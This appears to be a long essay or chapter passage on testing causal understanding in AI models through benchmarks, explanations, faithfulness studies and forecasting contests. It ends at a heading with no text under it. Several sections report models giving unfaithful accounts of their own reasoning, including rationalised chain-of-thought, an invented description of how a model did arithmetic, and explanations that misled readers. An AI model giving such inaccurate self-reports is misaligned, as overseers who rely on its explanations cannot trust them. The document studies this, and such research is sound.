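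Other researchers ask about the real world and rely on human judgement for the answers. In *METER* (2026), models answer questions about passages of text at three levels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5 per cent on identifying the causal relations in a passage, close to the human score of 95.8 per cent. On counterfactual questions, people scored 91.0 per cent, Qwen3-Next-Thinking 72.5 per cent and GPT-4o 69.0 per cent. The test partly measures reading comprehension, since the passage supplies the causes. People missed 9 per cent of the counterfactual questions either because they made mistakes or because the official answers are debatable, and no observation could settle which.

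*The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes WhatIfBench, a benchmark of open-ended questions whose consequences unfold over a long chain of events. The researchers turn each written answer into a diagram of causes and effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, which the researchers attribute to more stable mechanisms in those fields. Experts also agree more about the effects of building a bridge from a different steel than about the effects of a war ending differently, so low scores in other fields may partly reflect disagreement with the marker.

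Published research gives firmer answers, though usually about groups. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests language models on 40 real policy evaluations by economists or other researchers, using their findings as the correct answers. The models did well when a finding matched intuition but failed when it was counterintuitive. The paper suggests that a wrong first impression can steer all the reasoning that follows, so thinking step by step doesn't correct it.

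Their result bears on the common suspicion that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal claims from their training text. The model's errors on the surprising findings suggest that it relied on general beliefs about how policies work, which were sometimes false. The studies were public, but a model that had memorised their findings should have been right about the surprising ones too. Such general beliefs are a real but limited form of causal knowledge, much like that of an intelligent person who hasn't read the research.

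To rule out recall, testers can ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how much a reminder letter will raise attendance at medical appointments, and compare its predictions with the results when they arrive. This checks answers about interventions against the real world, so it avoids the main weakness of invented worlds. A model could still succeed by relying on a new experiment's resemblance to many old ones. Scientists do this too, so it is legitimate, but success is more impressive when the experiments are unusual or the results surprise experts.

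Scores on such a test, like those for forecasts of individual lives, should be compared with the highest achievable score. Suppose the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each experiment measures its effect with a standard error of 2 points. Someone who knew every true effect would have a correlation of only √(4/8), or about 0.71, with the measured results, so a model with a correlation of 0.65 would be close to the limit. If the experiments were larger and their standard error fell to half a point, the limit would be about 0.97, and 0.65 would be well below it. A low score therefore counts against a model's understanding only if the experiments were precise enough to allow a higher one.

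Forecasts of experiments can't test claims about single cases, such as whether the antibiotic saved a particular tuberculosis patient. Still, nobody doubts that a man who fell from a tenth-floor window would have lived if he had stayed inside, because we know the mechanisms and have tested them in countless other cases. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about Newtonian physics and molecular biology, where scientists sometimes know the mechanisms well enough to calculate counterfactuals directly. We can then be no more confident in a claim about a single case than in the mechanism behind it, and to judge the mechanism, we have to examine the explanation given for the claim.

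## Testing understanding with explanations

A teacher can test a pupil's understanding by asking why ice floats. This usually works with people because someone who can put a thought into words normally understands it. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that when a person says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather and have felt rain on their skin.

But people can explain things fluently and be wrong, as Galileo was about the tides. They can also repeat a true explanation without understanding it, as the sailor would if he read aloud from Newton's *Principia*. A test of understanding therefore has to require something that a person couldn't supply just by memorising the explanation.

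### Seeing what follows without calculating

De Regt and Dieks call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Their main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Anyone who pictures a gas this way can see that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises, though finding out by how much takes a formula.

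An examiner could test this by asking only for the direction of an effect and the reason for it, in cases that textbooks rarely discuss. Suppose two identical flasks in a vacuum hold helium and xenon at the same temperature and pressure, and someone makes the same tiny hole in each. Which gas escapes faster? At equal temperatures, light atoms move faster than heavy ones, so more helium atoms reach the hole each second. A xenon atom is about 33 times as heavy, so the helium atoms move about √33, or 5.7, times as fast, but you can answer without that number. Guessing gives the right direction half the time, so the examiner should ask at least ten questions. A guesser would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts. Some questions should have the answer "no difference".

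The phrase "without exact calculation" fits people better than machines. A program that simulated every atom would get the direction of every effect right, which would count as understanding by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard. De Regt and Dieks have a practical reason to require more, because a scientist with no feel for a theory doesn't know which calculations are worth doing.

Passing the test also shows a grasp of the theory, but the theory may be false. Chemists once believed that heat was a fluid whose particles repel each other, and they could see just as easily that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure, because the extra fluid would push outwards. De Regt and Dieks therefore also require the theory to agree with observation.

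### Whether tracking every step is enough

Many researchers in the debate over AI look for understanding in a world model, but Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three cases in *Beyond World Models* to argue that someone could track a domain's states perfectly without understanding it.

Their first case is a computer made of dominoes, imagined by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel round the network repeatedly. To test whether a number is prime, the operator sets up that many dominoes in a row and tips the first. If the network finds a divisor, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. With 641 dominoes, the stretch stays standing. Someone who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that no neighbouring domino ever fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

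That explanation also answers more what-if questions. With 643 dominoes the stretch would stay standing, because 643 is prime, and with 639 it would fall, because 639 is 9 × 71. The explanation would also apply to a computer that used water pipes. The domino-tracker could find out about 643 by rerunning the whole simulation, but would have no idea what to expect from the pipes.

The second case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who distinguished checking a proof from understanding it. He observed that most people want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof uses all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime. For 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3,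 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs off all the triples except one, so their number must be odd. Swapping y and z pairs each triple with a different one unless y equals z, so an odd number of triples must include at least one where y equals z. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 3² + 2².

A reader can check every step of this proof without seeing why anyone would think of those triples. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad has listed abilities that show more understanding than checking does, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step was natural to try, and summarising the strategy. Exam questions can test these abilities well, although a student can memorise the answers for a famous proof.

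The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump inwards. Bohr restricted the orbits to explain why heated hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, such as a red line at 656 nanometres. The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody understands a theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve. By that standard, a student who could picture the jumps and calculate the red line's wavelength would not understand Bohr's theory without knowing why he restricted the orbits. This seems the weakest of the three cases, because it concerns understanding a theory rather than understanding atoms. A student who learned modern quantum mechanics without its history would understand hydrogen better than Bohr did in 1913.

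Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model's states could include abstract facts. A world model of the domino computer, for example, might include "641 is prime" alongside the positions of the dominoes. They answer that if researchers may add any state they like, no failure could show that a world model falls short of understanding. This objection is fair when researchers add states after a failure, but they can also name an abstract state in advance and look for it.

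Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a case in which a language model's answer depended on an abstract internal state, in this case a diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, including high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced the computation and found that the symptoms had activated an internal pattern for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the question. When they suppressed the pattern, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits its second hypothesis, a disorder of the bile system.

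### Stories that fit any outcome

People often overestimate how well they can explain things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out step by step how each device works and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. They were much less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, and about the plots of films. Trying to explain a device apparently shows people what they don't know about it, as long as they can recognise the gaps in their explanation, which is easier with a zip than with a society.

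The sociologist Duncan Watts argued in *Common Sense and Sociological Explanations* (2014) that sociologists often explain what people did by imagining reasons that would make sense in their situation, then mistake the satisfaction of having made sense of it for evidence about the cause. He had earlier illustrated this danger with Paul Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of a study of American soldiers in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld listed several findings, then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite of each one. One item on his list was that men from the country were in better spirits in the army than men from the city. This seems obvious because country men were used to hardship, but the opposite also seems obvious because city men were used to crowds and to taking orders.

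Watts concluded that sociologists should test such explanations like any other causal claim, including by predicting new cases. In *Verstehen for Sociology* (2017), Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman replied that sociologists need verstehen, Max Weber's word for understanding people's actions from their own point of view, to find good explanations and recognise bad ones. The Fragile Families interviews partly support them. The interviews turned up possible causes that the survey had missed, such as Lola's neighbour, but did not show how much each one mattered. Watts seems right that making sense of an outcome is not evidence of its cause. Turco and Zuckerman also seem right that researchers who stopped trying to make sense of outcomes would have fewer causes to test.

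Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, uses the term "fake explanation" for an account that would fit the opposite result equally well. In his 2007 essay of that name, a physics teacher shows her class a metal plate beside a radiator. The side nearer the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest heat conduction as the cause, but the teacher had just turned the plate round. They would surely have given the same answer if the near side had been warm, so it explained nothing. A student who understood conduction would have said that the near side should be warmer.

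### Offering a model the opposite result

Yudkowsky's point suggests a test. Researchers collect 100 experimental findings and write a reversed version of each. If a reminder letter raised attendance at appointments, for example, the reversed finding is that it lowered attendance. They show the model one version at a time, in separate conversations, and ask it either to explain the result or to say that it doubts it. Suppose the model confidently explains 90 of the true findings and 90 of the reversed ones. Its explanations are then no evidence of which results are real. If it explained 90 of the true findings but only 30 of the reversed ones, its explanations would be evidence. If someone thought a finding equally likely to be true or reversed, the model's explanation should move them to odds of 3 to 1 that it was true.

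The findings have to be unpublished so that the model can't recall them. The model might also explain a false result just to be polite, as a student might with a teacher, so the instructions should say that doubting a result is as acceptable as explaining it. Some of the true findings should be surprising, because language models failed on counterintuitive findings in the test on real policy evaluations. A model with that weakness would explain the reversed version of a surprising finding more readily than the true one, and would score worse than chance on those findings.

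Some failures on this test should not count against a model. The ecologist could explain a crash or a boom in year 100 equally well, and she would be right to, because her rule allows both. We can blame someone for accepting the wrong result only if their theory implies which result will occur, so the examiner must pick findings on which the model, or the theory it relies on, makes a definite claim.

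The closest large-scale experiment to this test uses facts instead of findings. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether the second came out later than the first. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked 15 leading models and a baseline model each question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and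 126 times to the second.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as a contradiction only if the model was far more accurate on one question than on the other, and if its error matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this strict standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49 per cent of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the most careful models of early 2025, did so on 0.04 per cent when allowed a small amount of reasoning.

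They interpret the failures as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer and then finds reasons for it. They accept that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls. But they could partly detect the leaning in a model's internal activity before the model began to reason, which supports their interpretation.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

If explaining a concept shows understanding, whoever explains it should also be able to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether language models can do both. They observe that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give the wrong definition and write incorrect haikus, so one or two questions expose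 the mistake. An exam is a fair test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings follow the same patterns. Otherwise, the model may answer the usual questions perfectly and still lack the concept, which the researchers call potemkin understanding.

They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

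| Task | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | about 27% (guessing: 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete an ABAB poem, it paired "out" with "soft" as a rhyme. When asked whether those words rhyme, it answered no.

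The result is less damning than its name. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that no competent person would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but would misjudge whether a Reddit post commits it, which was one of the tasks. The seven models they tested also date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are far stronger. They are still right that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, because the model's training text contains definitions.

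Queloz and Beckmann dispute the conclusion that the model has no understanding behind its definition, since it did state the rule and spot the error. They compare a language model to a jury whose members work in relays, with no foreman, and leave notes for one another. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and a sound one may go unused or be overruled. Rai and colleagues, for example, found that some models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised the models' accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. On this view, a model can understand rhyme schemes when it explains them and fail to use that understanding when it writes. Both sides accept that we can't infer one ability from the other as we do with people, which matters more than whether we call this partial understanding or an illusion.

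The success of a model's choices and the accuracy of its explanations can differ in either direction. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune computer programs and explain their choices. When the models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, their choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In that task, the hardware hides most of the causes. When they adjusted the training of a machine-learning model, where the measurements reveal more, their explanations were right more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. With only two tasks and large uncertainty, we can't be sure that visibility made the difference. But the explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from them whether the choices or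 the explanations were more likely to be wrong.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Models also explain their own answers. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and combining them gives 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. This correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it is a false account of what the model did.

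The two failings have different consequences. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance may give the textbook signs as her reasons when she actually relied on something else, but she still understands measles. A false account of one's own reasoning is therefore only weak evidence against understanding the subject. However, we can't use a false account to find out how the answer was reached, or to judge from that whether the next answer will be sound.

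The usual way to check whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to plant a misleading hint in a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 models with downloadable weights in which faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. A model's reasoning can also include things its answer leaves out. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models asked for recommendations object to a false assumption in the request. Across seven reasoning models, the final answer did not mention the false assumption in 27 per cent of the cases where the reasoning had identified it. Grading only the answers would have underestimated how often those models noticed it.

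### Whether an explanation lets a reader foresee the next answer

A more forgiving test is whether an explanation is informative, even if it isn't a literal record of the computation. If a model attributes its diagnosis of heart disease mainly to the patient's age, a reader should be able to guess its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics that differed in at most two or so respects. Five other models acted as readers, and guessed the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

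gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of readers' errors that the explanation removes, so if readers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent, which is good news for anyone who wants to supervise models by reading their explanations. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. For one model with a gain of about 36 per cent, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question could have reached only 78 per cent.

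Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five readers. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would avoid active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men, although the numbers were still equal.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped because models know something about themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the replacements produced about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what a sensible reason for the answer would be, which an unrelated model could supply. Models do seem to have some private knowledge of their reasons, since their own explanations were consistently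 better by 2 to 4 points.

Human readers gained far less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without its explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a gain of 14 correct guesses out of 700. Yet reading the explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence when they had to write an explanation. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but did harm when they included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it.

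AI judges in the same study improved by about 15 to 31 points on average, but they agreed with the human guesses only about 60 per cent of the time, so they are questionable substitutes for people. They may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a simpler program would sort texts, such as biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. They chose the cases so that the program was wrong on half of them, which meant that a judge who always named the correct category would have scored 50 per cent. Yet on several sets of texts the AI judges scored over 70 per cent without an explanation, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the program. Explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1" to block this shortcut, the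 best "explanation" only revealed which category each label stood for.

### Who should grade an explanation, and how

Traditionally, an expert grades explanations against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions themselves and accepted one of a Shakespearean sonnet only if it gave the right rhyme scheme and metre. This method catches vague answers but not memorized ones, since any reference book gives both. Experts can avoid this problem by asking for something nobody has written down, such as which gas escapes faster. They should also decide on the right answer before reading the explanation, because the explanation could sway them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written arguments raised people's ratings of implausible answers to everyday questions and, oddly, lowered their ratings of highly plausible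 ones.

An AI judge is cheaper and more easily swayed by appearances. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers gave five AI judges false labels for the material they were assessing, and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 per cent of the time. Other judges may fill in what an answer leaves out. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), one definition said that a backup component stays idle until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When researchers deleted the last four words, a model supplied them in its own reasoning and marked the definition correct. Such a judge credits the answer with the judge's own knowledge, so an answer that uses the right vocabulary but omits the crucial link will score well.

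Checking consistency needs no expert and gives no credit for style. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.0's in fewer than 5 per cent. But Gemini 2.0 misapplied the concepts about as often as GPT-4o, and somewhat more often on the editing task. A consistency check is a good way to catch a model that has no settled view, but it can't distinguish a true view from a false one that the model holds firmly.

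The remaining method is to test whether a learner can solve new problems better, without help, after reading the explanation. Asking learners whether the explanation was useful would instead measure the kind of confidence that rose in Hong and Roth's study. Done properly, the test rewards fluency only where fluency helps people learn. Its limitation is that it measures the quality of the explanation, not whether its author understands the subject, just as people can learn physics from a good textbook that has no understanding of its own.

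A learner can ask a teacher questions that a textbook's author didn't foresee, such as what would happen with xenon, or whether the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. The answers commit the teacher to claims that may turn out wrong, as Douglas wanted explanations to do, and an examiner can check those claims regardless of how well they are worded. Being scored this way can be humbling, as it has been for professional political experts who had to make forecasts.

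## What forecasting scores reveal about understanding

If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, she hasn't made a mistake, because she gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance. We can only judge her by a run of forecasts. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

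### Splitting a score into its parts

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three quantities. Put all the questions to which the forecaster gave the same probability into one group. Group k has nₖ questions, a forecast of fₖ, and a share oₖ of events that happened. Across all N questions, the share that happened is o. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

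calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 40 per cent likely happen 40 per cent of the time. She has high resolution if she sorts the questions into groups in which events happen at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

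Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 10 happen. Anna always says 10 per cent. Beth says 40 per cent for 20 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5 per cent for the other 80, of which 2 happen. Carla says 80 per cent for the same 20 events and 0 for the rest.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
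| Beth | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Carla | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Anna has shown that she knows the base rate, which she could have learned by counting past outcomes. Beth's score is 25 per cent better than Anna's, equivalent to an R² of 0.25, and the events she rated most likely were 16 times as likely to happen as the others. She has found something that correlates with the outcome, though it could be a sign of it rather than a cause, like the rash that appeared a week before the illness.

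Carla knows exactly as much as Beth about which events are likely, but she scores worse than Anna. If all of Carla's 80 per cent forecasts were changed to 40 per cent, and her 0 per cent forecasts to 2.5 per cent, she would match Beth. So a forecaster can know a domain fairly well and still get a bad Brier score because she badly overrates what she knows. Some AI forecasting systems include a final step that makes this sort of correction automatically.

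A poor score can also come from the questions. A physicist who forecasts whether each of 100 iodine-131 atoms will decay in the next eight days should say 50 per cent every time. She'll get a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing about iodine and guesses 50 per cent. Easy questions can produce good scores without much understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, and concludes that we can only compare forecasters with each other. Comparison shows that the sunrise record is ordinary, but it can't distinguish competent forecasters from the ignorant one on the iodine questions, because they all get the same score.

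Forecasting scores also depend on current information. A scholar of Ethiopian politics who hasn't seen a newspaper for six months will probably forecast worse than someone who knows little about the country but has read this morning's election results. Her lower score would therefore be weak evidence about whether she understands Ethiopian politics.

Luck also affects forecasting scores. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster with quite noisy probabilities beats a perfect one 24 per cent of the time.

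### Tetlock's experts

The best-known use of forecasting scores is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces it to the 1980s, when eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would follow. Tetlock couldn't tell from their arguments who was right, so he collected forecasts. By 2003 he had about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

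Most of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's economic growth or its governing party's hold on power might stay about the same, go up or go down. The expert divided a probability of 100 per cent among the three. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of several simple rules. One rule gave each outcome a probability of one third, while others used the base rate or predicted that recent trends would continue. He also gave some of the questions to undergraduates, along with a short briefing.

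The experts beat the undergraduates easily. They had some resolution, but they were so overconfident that their calibration was worse than if they had assigned each outcome a probability of one third. About 15 per cent of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't. The simple rules did at least as well as the experts, and statistical models fitted to each country's past did much better. Specialists on a region were hardly more accurate than experts on other subjects who followed the news.

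How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. The hedgehogs confidently explained events with a single theory, and their forecasts were the least accurate. Among them, specialists making long-range forecasts in their own field did worst. The experts whom journalists called most often also tended to be more overconfident.

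These results are strong evidence for the view that explanation without prediction is empty. Every hedgehog had a theory that made sense of the Cold War, but the theories contradicted each other, so most of them must have been wrong. Nobody could have told which ones were wrong from how convincing they sounded. The rule "expect more of the same", which contains no theory, predicted at least as well as the hedgehogs did.

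Some of the experts replied that they had been nearly right, or right except about the timing. Tetlock found that they used this defence much more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right, although a forecast can narrowly succeed as easily as it can narrowly fail.

A more serious reply is that politics may be nearly impossible to predict, so even people who understand it well would score badly. That could explain the experts' poor resolution but not their poor calibration, because someone who knows that a domain is unpredictable should avoid the bold probabilities they gave. Statistical models did better on the same questions, so the experts were not close to the limit of what could be predicted. Later contests also suggest that politics is not entirely unpredictable. Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock's team competed in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of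 the US intelligence services, and found that the best 2 per cent or so of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, kept their lead from one year to the next.

Woodward would object that Tetlock asked the wrong sort of question. An economist may know what a devaluation does to exports without knowing whether a government will devalue. This seems right, and Tetlock's results neither refute nor support the economist's claim about exports. But the experts' advice consisted largely of such what-if claims, and an adviser who was badly overconfident about the claims Tetlock could check doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt on the ones he couldn't.

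Foxes, the forecasters who weighed many considerations, did better than those who applied one theory, and both groups did better than undergraduates given a page of facts. This gives some support to the view that understanding improves prediction, though additional knowledge helped only up to a point.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI forecasts are now usually compared with those of superforecasters. In the original 2024 round of ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. Software generates some of the questions, called "dataset" questions, from records of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The rest, called "market" questions, come from websites such as Polymarket, where people bet on or forecast events. To keep the answers out of the training data, the organisers ask only about events that haven't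 happened yet.

Since March 2026 they have reported a Brier Index, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as a scale on which, after an adjustment for question difficulty, 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess. Before that adjustment, the index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which would give Anna 70 and Beth 74. According to Lightning Rod, a company that makes forecasting models, the superforecasters' median forecast led the table in July 2026 with 69.3, and the company's own model was fourth with 67.7. Anna's 70 doesn't make her a superforecaster, since her questions had a base rate of 10 per cent and theirs were harder.

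The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally skilled, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no model had done before. In the spring, Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasts, had reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the humans were ahead on both of the benchmark's kinds of question.

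The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the organisers have to extrapolate to estimate how they would do against the models of 2026, which weakens the comparison. The organisers planned a new human round for the autumn.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this by having people and programs answer the same questions in the same months. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. In Metaculus's own bots, one program gathers news about the question. Before giving a probability, a language model then has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each that leads to "no" and to "yes".

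Metaculus then compared the median forecast of the ten best bots with the median forecast of the professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did.

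| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, shows that the professionals' lead over the bots has shrunk to a size that chance would easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

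The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, which was not true a year and a half ago.

### What the forecasting bots have shown

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, offers an explanation that bears directly on understanding. He used to think that AI would lag because it lacks people's feel for how things tend to go. He now thinks that people often use judgement as a shortcut, because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis for almost every part of a question, looking up how often similar things have happened, and can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents, and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

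If he's right, much of the bots' success comes from current information and many base rates. That is more knowledge than Anna has, but a very diligent clerk could gather it too, and it leaves open how much the bots know about why elections or papal journeys turn out as they do.

Some of the success may require even less understanding. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) points out that the Brier score rewards a forecaster for copying a public price. A model that repeats a betting market's probabilities gets the market's calibration and resolution, but shows only that it can read the price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026, the leading models added almost no information beyond the market price, and bigger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round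 with data. That is only one round, and the paper appeared in June, before Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on market questions. Still, to find out what a forecaster understands, we should score what it adds to the market price rather than its raw accuracy.

Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are a harder test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports, from conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year earlier. The experts there thought the systems were improving gradually but were still behind superforecasters.

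Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the causal question behind it. The Democrats might win because the economy was already bad, and then a bad economy would tend to follow their victories even if they didn't cause it. This is again the difference between seeing and doing, and nobody can rerun an election to test it. The institute instead has AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play on many times and count the results. They hope the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting in the game will resemble the gap in the world, which is plausible but would need checking.

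Alexander's other exception is AI itself. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it did. One in twenty of a well-calibrated forecaster's 5 per cent events will happen, so a single miss proves little. But a long series of misses in the same direction suggests that methods built on base rates do badly where the past is no longer a good guide, which is also where we'd most like a forecaster to understand what is going on.

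### Models that know nothing after a certain date

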